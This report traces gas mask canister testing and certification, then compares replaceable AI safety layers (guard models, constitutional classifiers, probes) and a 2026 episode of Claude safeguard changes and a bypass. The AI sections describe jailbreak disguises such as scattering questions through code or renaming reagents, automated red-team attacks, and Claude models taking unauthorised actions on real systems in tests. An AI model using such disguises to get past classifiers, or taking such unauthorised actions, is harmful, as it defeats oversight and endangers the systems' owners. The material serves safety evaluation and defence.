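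The chemists reported efficiency, the percentage of the gas that the sorbent removed (100% minus the breakthrough percentage). The service time was the number of minutes until efficiency fell to 99%.

A single service time could mislead because a good sorbent needs two separate qualities. Capacity is the total amount of gas it can hold, and activity is its ability to catch highly concentrated gas as the air rushes past. The chemists measured soda lime's capacity with 1,000 ppm of diphosgene, a low concentration that took a long time to fill it, and its activity with 10,000 ppm of phosgene.

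They also tested hardness by shaking the sorbent with thirty steel balls for half an hour and weighing the grains that stayed whole. A soft sorbent could have done well in a glass tube but crumbled on a march, filling the canister with dust and making it hard to breathe through.

Fieldner and colleagues recommended testing industrial sorbents against two or three representative gases instead of every gas a worker might meet. They said the tests should use sulphur dioxide, a stronger acid gas such as chlorine, and, for charcoal, a vapour such as chloropicrin. NIOSH's eleven test agents follow the same principle. This approach saves a great deal of work, but it depends on the untested gases behaving like the tested ones.

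Technicians first tested the canister for leaks by putting it under water, raising the air pressure inside and looking for bubbles. They then measured its breathing resistance at an airflow of 85 litres a minute. The resistance could not exceed 3 inches (about 76 mm) of water pressure. NIOSH's present limit is about a third lower.

Next, a machine drew contaminated air through the canister at a steady 32 litres a minute. The table gives the standard concentrations.

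| Test gas | Concentration | Main use of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 5,000 ppm | Soda lime, or a mixed filling |
| Phosgene | 5,000 ppm | Mixed filling, as an alternative to chlorine |
| Chloropicrin | 2,500 ppm | Charcoal, or a mixed filling |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 2,000 ppm | Soda lime, or a mixed filling |

Smoke required a separate test, because the gas tests could not be used to tell whether particles would get through. The technicians burned sticks of tobacco, rosin and potassium nitrate and sent the smoke through the canister at 85 litres a minute. They compared a jet of filtered smoke with a jet of unfiltered smoke under a strong lamp, and diluted the unfiltered jet with air until the two looked equally bright. If 1,485 of the 1,500 cubic centimetres in the diluted jet were air, the filter was 99% efficient.

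Machine tests were more consistent than tests on people, who breathe at different rates and notice gas at different concentrations. But a steady flow is not much like breathing, and machines could not test how well a mask fit the face. Fieldner and colleagues therefore required men to test each new design against every gas it was meant to stop, including at the highest concentration likely in use. The Chemical Warfare Service also built machines that imitated breathing and found their results agreed very well with the human tests.

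By the end of the war, gas mask researchers had carried out about 40,000 canister tests. Roughly 6,000 of these were checks on production, covering about 0.2% of the canisters the army's factories had made. The other 34,000 or so were for development, such as trying a new filling or checking protection against a new gas.

### How long a canister lasted

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why no maker could promise a canister's life in hours alone.

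Suppose a canister contains 150 g of sorbent, and each gram can hold 0.2 g of gas. The canister can hold 150 × 0.2 = 30 g of gas. If the wearer breathes 30 litres (0.03 cubic metres) of air a minute, and the air contains 2 g of gas per cubic metre, the canister takes in 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 g of gas every minute. It can last at most 30 ÷ 0.06 = 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours.

At ten times the concentration, 20 g per cubic metre, the limit is 50 minutes. For phosgene, that concentration is almost exactly the 5,000 ppm the Americans used in their machine tests. If the wearer also started running and breathed 60 litres a minute, the limit would fall to 25 minutes.

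These are upper limits because gas begins to escape before the sorbent is full. The grains nearest the inlet fill first, and the zone where the sorbent is still catching gas moves towards the outlet. Breakthrough occurs when the front of that zone reaches the outlet, while some grains behind it still have room. Faster breathing or a shallower bed leaves a larger share of the sorbent unused, since the gas has less time to reach a grain and stick.

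Fieldner and colleagues used the inverse relation between concentration and canister life to correct their results when the gas supply drifted by up to 5%. The relation also fits the ammonia canister, whose life halved when the concentration doubled. But it does not account for other conditions, such as temperature. The Chemical Warfare Service found that a standard canister lasted 60% longer against phosgene at −13°C than at 40°C, while its life against chloropicrin hardly changed.

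A wearer cannot see how much capacity a canister has left, so NIOSH tells responders to set a schedule for changing canisters before using one against a gas or vapour. For chemical warfare agents, it adds a second limit of two or eight hours, depending on the exposure, counted from first contact. That includes time spent outside the contaminated area, and re-entry does not restart the count. This second limit applies to the whole respirator because these agents can also pass through the mask's materials.

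### What an approval covers

Federal approval of respirators in the United States began with self-contained breathing apparatus, which had no filter for poison gas. In August 1919, after handing its war work to the army, the Bureau of Mines set up Schedule 13, a scheme for certifying this apparatus for mine rescue. Spelce and colleagues date the first approval to 15 January 1920, although their summary gives 1919. Breathing apparatus was a sensible place to start, because the air in a mine after an explosion may contain carbon monoxide and too little oxygen. The bureau later approved gas masks too, and NIOSH does this work today.

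NIOSH refuses to certify separate components for a physical reason as well as an administrative one. Mustard gas and the nerve gas sarin can soak through many materials, so NIOSH tests every part that separates the wearer's air from the air outside. A canister could pass all its own tests and still be part of a dangerous mask if the facepiece let mustard gas through.

Approval also depends on how the maker builds the mask. Under the eCFR, an applicant must submit drawings, specifications, its own test results and a quality control plan. NIOSH may test a prototype, but it does not issue a certificate until it has examined parts from the regular production line. The certificate states any limits on use, and NIOSH later audits the factory and tests masks already on the market. Approval is in effect an assurance that the mask a customer buys matches one that passed a particular set of tests,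 and it does not cover gases outside those tests.

European rules treat the filter and the facepiece as separate products. A letter on the filter shows which family of gases it protects against, and a number from 1 to 3 shows its capacity. A is for most organic vapours, B for inorganic gases such as chlorine, E for acid gases such as sulphur dioxide, and K for ammonia. An A2 filter therefore has a medium capacity for organic vapours on any facepiece. A separate standard covers the facepiece, and another, EN 148-1, specifies the thread that joins the two.

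The European thread is the same 40 mm thread that NIOSH requires on canisters for emergency responders. Because two approval systems share it, a buyer cannot tell which promises apply just from the fact that a canister fits a mask. AirBoss, a gas mask maker, publishes a table of facepieces that accept filters with this thread. It labels the table "mechanical interface only" and warns that performance also depends on the seal, the airflow and the user's training.

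The European system makes it easier to combine products, while the American one gives stronger evidence about a particular combination. Under either system, the complete mask still needs to be tested on a face. The European approach works as well as it does because a filter's performance depends little on the facepiece. If the same air passes through the same sorbent at the same speed, the sorbent will capture about the same amount of gas.

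American practice does allow mixing in a crisis. In a notice about a proposed change to its standard, the National Personal Protective Technology Laboratory, the part of NIOSH that tests respirators, traces the demand for interoperable canisters to responders' experience of the 2001 terrorist attacks. The Synergist (2016), a magazine for workplace health specialists, quotes a later notice in which the laboratory calls the practice "emergency interchange". Giving up the approved configuration on a commander's order makes sense if the alternative is a spent canister or none.

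The common screw thread limits mask design, and some users have wanted to avoid it. The notice about changing the standard concerned a request from the US Defense Department, whose new mask had two filters on bayonet mounts instead of one on a screw thread. As a compromise, the manufacturer Avon supplied each canister with a threaded adapter so that the canister would fit any approved mask. A user with both an Avon facepiece and an Avon canister could remove the adapter and connect the two directly, which brought the canister much closer to the face.

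### What no canister could fix

Mustard gas was the clearest example of a threat that bypassed the filter. It is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly, and both the liquid and its vapour burn skin. It soaks through wool and cotton, and through rubber fairly quickly. The canister stopped the vapour from reaching the lungs but did not protect the rest of the body.

In US Army medical records, mustard gas accounts for about 27,700 hospital admissions and 600 deaths among American troops, and phosgene for about 6,800 admissions and 66 deaths. Doctors did not record the type of gas for nearly half of the roughly 70,500 gas admissions, so the true figures for both were probably higher.

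The American Expeditionary Forces reported that the worst of these cases came from damage to the airways, which the respirator would have prevented. But men had little reason to put it on, because mustard gas had a faint, not unpleasant smell and the first symptoms usually appeared three to twelve hours after exposure. Men who spent hours testing the air for the gas gradually lost the ability to smell it.

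German gunners planned for this. A captured document advised firing mustard gas shells between one and four in the morning. Enemy soldiers would wear their masks at first, then take them off a few hours later when the smell had gone. After sunrise, warmth would evaporate the liquid left on the ground, and the vapour would reach men who thought the danger was over.

None of the remedies for mustard gas involved the canister. Special troops received protective suits and gloves. Others rubbed an ointment called Sag paste on the parts of the body that sweat most and renewed it about every twelve hours. Soldiers washed off splashes with soap and water, spread chloride of lime on shell holes, and left their outer clothes at the entrance to a dugout because men had carried the gas inside on their clothing. According to the American Expeditionary Forces, the best protection was to leave the contaminated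 ground if the fighting allowed it.

Masks also failed when gas arrived before soldiers could put them on. German projectors were iron tubes that threw bombs holding about 16.5 pounds of liquefied gas each, and crews fired many at once. The flash and bang usually gave 12 to 22 seconds of warning before a dense cloud formed in the trench. A delay of a few seconds greatly increased casualties. Armies responded with sentries, horns and drill. By 1940 the War Department wanted every soldier to be able to hold his breath under stress for at least 20 seconds while he put on his mask.

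A poor fit let air in around the facepiece. In 1940 the US Army had five sizes of mask, and half its men needed the second smallest. After putting on a mask, a soldier pinched the hose shut and breathed in. If the facepiece collapsed against his face and he could get no air, the seal was good. He then spent about five minutes in a room full of tear gas, talking and moving about, so that any leak would irritate his eyes. The test also gave him confidence in the mask.

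Fit still limits protection more than the canister does. Even after a proper fit test, NIOSH gives the modern responder's mask a protection factor of 50, meaning it expects the air inside to contain up to one-fiftieth of the contamination outside. That is four times the 1/200 that counts as breakthrough in the phosgene test, so NIOSH evidently expects more gas to leak in around the face than to come through a working canister.

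A canister can clean air but cannot add oxygen to it. NIOSH sets the minimum oxygen level at 19.5% by volume at sea level, against about 21% in ordinary air. Military tunnellers in the First World War faced low oxygen and carbon monoxide from explosions, and the American Expeditionary Forces told them to use oxygen apparatus because their respirators would not protect them. Firefighters face the same two dangers, in smoke whose contents they rarely know. In 1971 an American standard for the fire service prohibited masks with filter canisters and allowed self-contained breathing apparatus instead.

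## Which AI safety layers can be replaced without retraining the model?

A developer can replace any safety layer outside the base model's weights without retraining that model. Replacing a layer that reads text takes less additional work than replacing one that reads the model's internal states, because text looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Internal states differ from model to model, so developers must fit a layer that reads them to one particular model.

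| Safety layer | What it reads | Work needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model with fixed categories | Text | Train or choose another guard, then set its threshold |
| Classifier that takes a written policy | Text and the policy | Rewrite the policy and test it |
| Adapter, such as a retrained final layer | Internal states | Retrain the adapter on this base model, then set its threshold |
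| Activation probe | Internal states | Refit the probe on this base model, then set its threshold |
| Safety training | Nothing, because it is part of the weights | Retrain the base model and test its behaviour again |

### From text classifiers to safety training

Operators can easily move a guard model from one base model to another, but many guard models have a fixed list of harms. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that an operator can switch off any of the 14 categories in Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, but must retrain the model to change how the categories are structured. Retraining a guard takes fairly little compute because guards can be small. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built one with 304 million weights. It scored 87.5 out of 100 on test data similar to its training data, compared with 86.8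 for a guard with 8 billion weights. On a different dataset, the larger guard scored higher, 82.1 to 79.0.

Some newer classifiers read the rules along with the request, so an operator can change what they block by editing a document. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such classifiers. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that two versions of Qwen3Guard, a guard with fixed categories, caught only about 2% of violations on a test built around user-written rules. The larger version of DynaGuard, which reads the rules, caught 69%.

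The wording of such a policy can change its verdict. Feng and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at an action breaks a rule against attempting it but not a rule against completing it. Trained classifiers also remain useful alongside written policies. According to TechInformed's summary of OpenAI's technical report, large classifiers trained on labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks than a model that reasons through a policy, and such a model may be too slow or expensive to run on everything.

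An adapter is a small set of added or retrained weights attached to an existing model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built something close to an adapter by retraining a separate copy of a Claude model's final layer to label requests as harmful or not. The copy reused the base model's earlier computation and did not change the model's answers. It detected harmful requests about as well as a separate classifier that cost a quarter as much to run as the base model. The researchers gave the copy's running cost as about 4% of the base model's, an illustrative figure because the real one is confidential.

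An activation probe is even smaller. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) calculate how many operations this takes for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. The probe needs about 377,000 operations (2 × 46 × 4,096) for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

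Developers can refit a probe to detect a new threat by running labelled examples through the base model and training the probe on the resulting internal states. They can't copy the probe to a different model, because the same position in that model's internal state may represent something else. Shire and Kim found that even an update to the same model can make the probe's existing threshold unreliable.

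Safety training is the hardest layer to replace. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues list its drawbacks as possible side effects on the model's performance, less freedom to patch the model later, and extra complexity in an already complicated training process.

### How a Constitutional Classifier is made

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example in which the permitted topics include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list helps keep the classifier from blocking every question about chemistry.

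The developers then ask a language model without refusal training to write requests on all these topics, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. To add variety, the developers translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them as known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless text.

The classifiers are language models trained on the labelled examples. In the 2025 design, one classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer as the base model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. In one version, its score is the highest estimate so far, so it never falls. This suits a system that cannot resume an answer after cutting it off.

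Finally, the developers set a threshold that flags an acceptably small share of ordinary conversations. To cover a new threat, they edit the rules and repeat the later steps without changing the base model.

Sharma and colleagues replaced their classifiers without retraining the model by writing a new constitution for chemical weapons and training new classifiers on it. The base model alone refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts in a test set. With the new classifiers, the system refused more than 95% but took 23.7% more compute to run.

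Anthropic also paid outsiders to red-team an earlier set of classifiers. In over 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak. One report appeared to contain one, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens. An attacker later found one universal jailbreak in a public challenge, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

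### A probe in front of a larger classifier

Attackers could exploit the 2025 design because one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question through a piece of computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Disguises like these also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another.

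Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

In the final 2026 version, a cheap probe watches every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

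final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, with a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −2, the final score would be 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each leads only to a second check. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges for that check. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

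Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not stop an answer. During training, they gave the most weight to the tokens that looked most harmful. Otherwise, the probe would have learned to flag the harmless opening of any exchange that later became harmful.

The final version uses about one-fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to computation. Anthropic describes the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 system. The probe did not cause that drop, since the refusal rate was 0.038% with the exchange classifier alone and only 0.073% with the team's own version of the older design.

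Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This was the lowest rate in the study, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the final version is safer than the previous one. The previous version, which used two text classifiers and no probe, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, a rate that would produce one or two in 198,000. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, with much effort and automated tools.

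The version with two text classifiers already used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's compute. Using a probe as the first stage cut the remaining compute by a factor of about eight, but tied the system more closely to the base model, because the probe reads the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The larger classifier reads text and could guard a different model, but that model would need a new probe and probably a new formula for combining the scores.

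### One specialist for each kind of threat

RouteGuard, published in May 2026, is the closest AI counterpart to a set of canisters for different gases. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained five small guard models, one each for AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads each conversation and sends it to one, several or none of the guard models. The system reports every violation the chosen models find.

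RouteGuard's best version correctly told safe conversations from unsafe ones 89.21% of the time, barely better than the 89.17% for the best single guard trained on the same data. The gap was wider on conversations from two sources left out of training, at 87.09% to 84.77%.

The specialists were more useful for naming the type of harm. Mo and colleagues measured this with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of a classifier's flags that are correct and the share of true cases it catches. If those shares are 80% and 60%, F1 is about 0.69, usually written as 69. For agents' actions, the small specialist scored 94, against 81 for a single guard of the same size, but for non-violent misconduct it scored about one point lower than the guard.

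A router can let a harmful request through by classifying it as harmless, in which case no specialist checks it. It can also send the request to the wrong specialist, which will probably answer "none" because it was trained to do so for anything outside its field.

Mo and colleagues tried several routers with the same five specialists, and accuracy on familiar data ranged from 71% to 89% depending on the router. They also replaced the specialists with five generalists, each trained on every category. The generalists were slightly better at naming harms with a small router, presumably because choosing the wrong generalist matters less, but the specialists did better with a larger router.

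Other routers make mistakes too. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system that picks which written policy applies to a request from an editable tree of policies, and it chose correctly in 93.1% of cases. Anthropic's probe is a similar gate, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who fools a weak first stage will never face the stronger second one. Armies avoided having to choose between filters by giving each soldier one canister for all the likely gases.

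Covering a new threat in RouteGuard requires adding a specialist and retraining the router to know when to use it. The existing specialists stay unchanged. Mo and colleagues retrained the router on a 20% sample of the data for all threats, old and new. They compared this with training a single guard on each new threat in turn, which made that guard worse at identifying the harms it had learned before. A single guard retrained on all the old and new data together would have been a stronger baseline.

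### Six updates to a guard model in production

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, uses a guard model with 1.7 billion weights to screen text going into and out of customers' AI systems, so updating the guard does not change the models it protects. Sangfor retrains the guard on all the data it has kept. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow the guard through six updates, starting from the version that went into service on 30 March 2026.

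An update begins when Sangfor's staff confirm that a new threat is getting past the guard and collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful, and check the labels. The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.

This selection matters because different versions of the guard made different kinds of errors. The original version caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. With role-play, the guard caught 97% of them but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones.

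The system then trains a new guard on all the examples kept so far. It deploys the guard if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the guard narrowly misses this standard, the system trains it for another round.

| Update | New threat | F1 before the update | F1 after it | F1 after all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
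| 2 | Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 3 | Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| 4 | Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| 5 | Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| 6 | Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard kept nearly all of its protection against earlier threats. Its final score on each threat was no more than 0.6 points below its score just after that threat's update. On six general safety tests, the final guard scored slightly higher than the original on five and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published attacks that Sangfor had not used in training, so what it learned generalized beyond its training examples.

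Each update helped much less against later threats. The first five raised the score on requests disguised as mathematics only from 58 to 69, and the sixth raised it to 97. In this respect the guard was less like charcoal than like a soaked hood, which needed new chemicals for new gases.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. These times don't include how long an attack went unnoticed. From April to June, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats by itself. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language, and Sangfor's staff took over.

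### A common interface for probes

A guard model needs only text, but a probe needs access to the software that runs the base model. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard connection so that engineers don't have to rebuild this software for every new detector. The idea comes from Linux, whose developers faced several rival security systems and built a framework that could load any of them.

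In the new framework, a detector turns the model's internal states into named scores. A written policy specifies which scores to use, when to check them and when to refuse. The shared software attaches each score to the right request and holds back the answer until it has confirmed that every check took place.

The first of these jobs is hard because a server processes many users' requests in one batch and moves them around as others finish. When Zhang and colleagues tested a server without proper bookkeeping, leaving the detectors and rules unchanged, it released 878 responses to harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. Similarly, a wearer of the Small Box Respirator could breathe gas through a torn hose no matter how good the canister was.

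The framework also let the team replace probes on Qwen3-4B with a transcoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal states into many simpler features, without changing the shared software. Moving to another model, Gemma-3-4B, required one new connection point. With each detector, the server kept at least 96% of its normal speed.

The probes reduced the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 39.4% to 3.3%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.8% to 3.1%. The size of the benefit depends on how responses are judged. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of responses as harmful without the probes and 8.4% with them.

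An operator can also switch on a rule for one threat. The transcoder's cybercrime rule cut the success rate of cybercrime requests from 46.5% to 1.0%. Rules can only refuse or stop an answer, so an added rule never weakens the others, but it can add false alarms.

This interface, like the screw thread on a gas mask canister, guarantees a connection but not protection. Someone must still fit probes to each base model and choose thresholds. Zhang and colleagues tested only single requests and did not test attackers who had adapted to a particular detector.

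### Safety outside the model or inside it

The case for modular layers starts from the many ways a system can fail. In their paper on robot guardrails, Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter that prevents collisions cannot tell when the handover is dangerous, while a language model that understands the danger reacts too slowly to prevent a collision. They also argue that catastrophes are too rare in training data for a model to learn to avoid them all.

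Built-in safety applies to every request, and Islam and Surdeanu note that it adds no computation when the model answers. It also needs no connecting software that could fail, like the software that let 128 extra tokens through.

Zhang and colleagues compared their probes with published results for six ways of training Qwen3-4B to be safer. The best, ThinkSafe, let 9.6% of HarmBench attacks succeed, compared with 3.3% for the probes. ThinkSafe did better on a second set of harmful requests, where 0.3% succeeded, compared with 1.4% for the probes. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The other five methods left HarmBench success rates between 32% and 44%, compared with 38% for the model without safety training. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the six methods, so small differences mean little, but good safety training can evidently work almost as well as a good external layer.

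External modules can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. If one module rejects the plan, the robot stops, still holding the pan. They propose that the modules share information about the risk, so that the robot could stay a metre away from the child and put the pan down somewhere else. This is sensible, but it makes the modules harder to replace one at a time, because each now depends on information from the others.

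An external layer is also not always independent of the main model. Kim and colleagues want it to share no weights or training objectives with that model, and as little training data as possible, since similar models may make the same mistakes. Constitutional Classifiers fall short of this because Anthropic builds them from Claude models to guard other Claude models, and the probe reads the guarded model's own activations. The probe and the larger classifier still make different mistakes, which suggests that even partial independence is useful.

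Developers can use both approaches. Zhang and colleagues say their framework could run on a safety-trained model, with probes fitted to that model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training base models to resist requests to disguise their answers, which would leave attackers fewer ways around the classifiers. But each time a developer retrained the base model this way, someone would have to recheck the probe and perhaps refit it.

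## What happened when safeguards were replaced on an unchanged model?

Between June and August 2026, Anthropic replaced safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at least three times without announcing any change to the model. The first replacement took about two days, the second less than three weeks and the third about two months. Separate safety layers made quick changes possible. The accuracy of the new layers is harder to judge, because none of the announcements included both a detection rate and a false-positive rate.

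### One model with several safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with separate classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). In Anthropic's own apps, users saw a notice whenever Opus 4.8 handled a request instead. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model (Anthropic, 2026), outside developers' software received a refusal by default, along with the category that triggered it. Developers could choose to have these requests sent to an Opus model.

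The fallback made a large difference in dangerous areas. In Anthropic's test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 without safeguards wrote a fully working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no separate hacking scores for Fable 5 because the product's classifiers flagged such work so consistently that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The replaceable layer therefore made roughly a tenfold difference on this test between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have identical weights.

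The cyber safeguard was a probe followed by a larger classifier, as in the Constitutional Classifiers of the previous section. On ExploitBench, where a model must build exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The purpose of such a benchmark is fairly obvious, so Anthropic also tested the safeguard against attackers. An automated attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever the safeguard stopped it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.

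In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. The contestants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, so real attackers would have more freedom. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one.

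Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had already developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards. The company needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch version, and then used it to exploit a Firefox flaw.

Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from a Norwegian research institute, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal test software or on large amounts of computing power. The review found these practices common in the industry, and credited Anthropic with explaining how it compared models in more detail than OpenAI or Google did.

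### Lifting one set of safeguards

Because the classifiers were separate, Anthropic could switch off one set for people who needed the model's full abilities in the area it covered. Members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones.

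Vetting users provides information that a classifier lacks, much as a factory manager knew which gas might leak. A bank's security team and a thief can send identical requests for exploit code, so even a perfect classifier could not always tell them apart from the text alone.

Anthropic has since turned these exceptions into two standing schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and biologists apply separately for the abilities they need. OpenAI's comparable *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after checks that include their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges on the program's page that the standard safeguards can hinder useful research.

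Removing a safeguard leaves the dangerous abilities in the base model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards in all these cases, although leaving them on might not have prevented every incident.

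### A hidden restriction, replaced in two days

At launch, Fable 5 had a fourth safeguard that users could not see. If it detected a request about building the most advanced AI models, such as designing chips to train them, it weakened the answer. The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal states to steer it, and attaching a small set of extra weights. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards.

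Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available AI models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the model in his own profession. A user who gets a poor answer needs to know whether the model is incapable or its abilities are being restricted. This matters even more to a researcher measuring those abilities. Lambert found the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and asked why AI research wasn't handled the same way.

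Besides objecting to the secrecy, Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

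Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would instead send such requests openly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. The change was probably quick because the fallback and the notices already existed for other subjects. The filter was now visible, as Lambert had demanded, although he wrote that the change did not fully restore his trust. The change did not resolve Howard's objection, because outsiders still could not use the model for the restricted work.

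### The June bypass

Within three days of the launch, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a step the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls unprecedented for AI models. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

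The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials describe a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic says it exposed none of that model's special abilities. In the company's tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's, but it rests on the company's own tests.

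Anthropic also argued that the bypass had let through only requests in the company's safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked by its classifiers as a precaution. In the scoring example from the first section, an operator would create such a margin by setting the threshold at 60 when 70 would be acceptable. If a disguise then lowered a request's score by 10 points, the request would get through only if it would have passed a threshold of 70 undisguised. However, the lower threshold also makes the classifier flag the harmless request that scored 62.

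A second dispute concerned how the companies and officials behaved. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process. It objected to recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

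Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier may not have been the only reason officials lifted the export restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, describe a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for its models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

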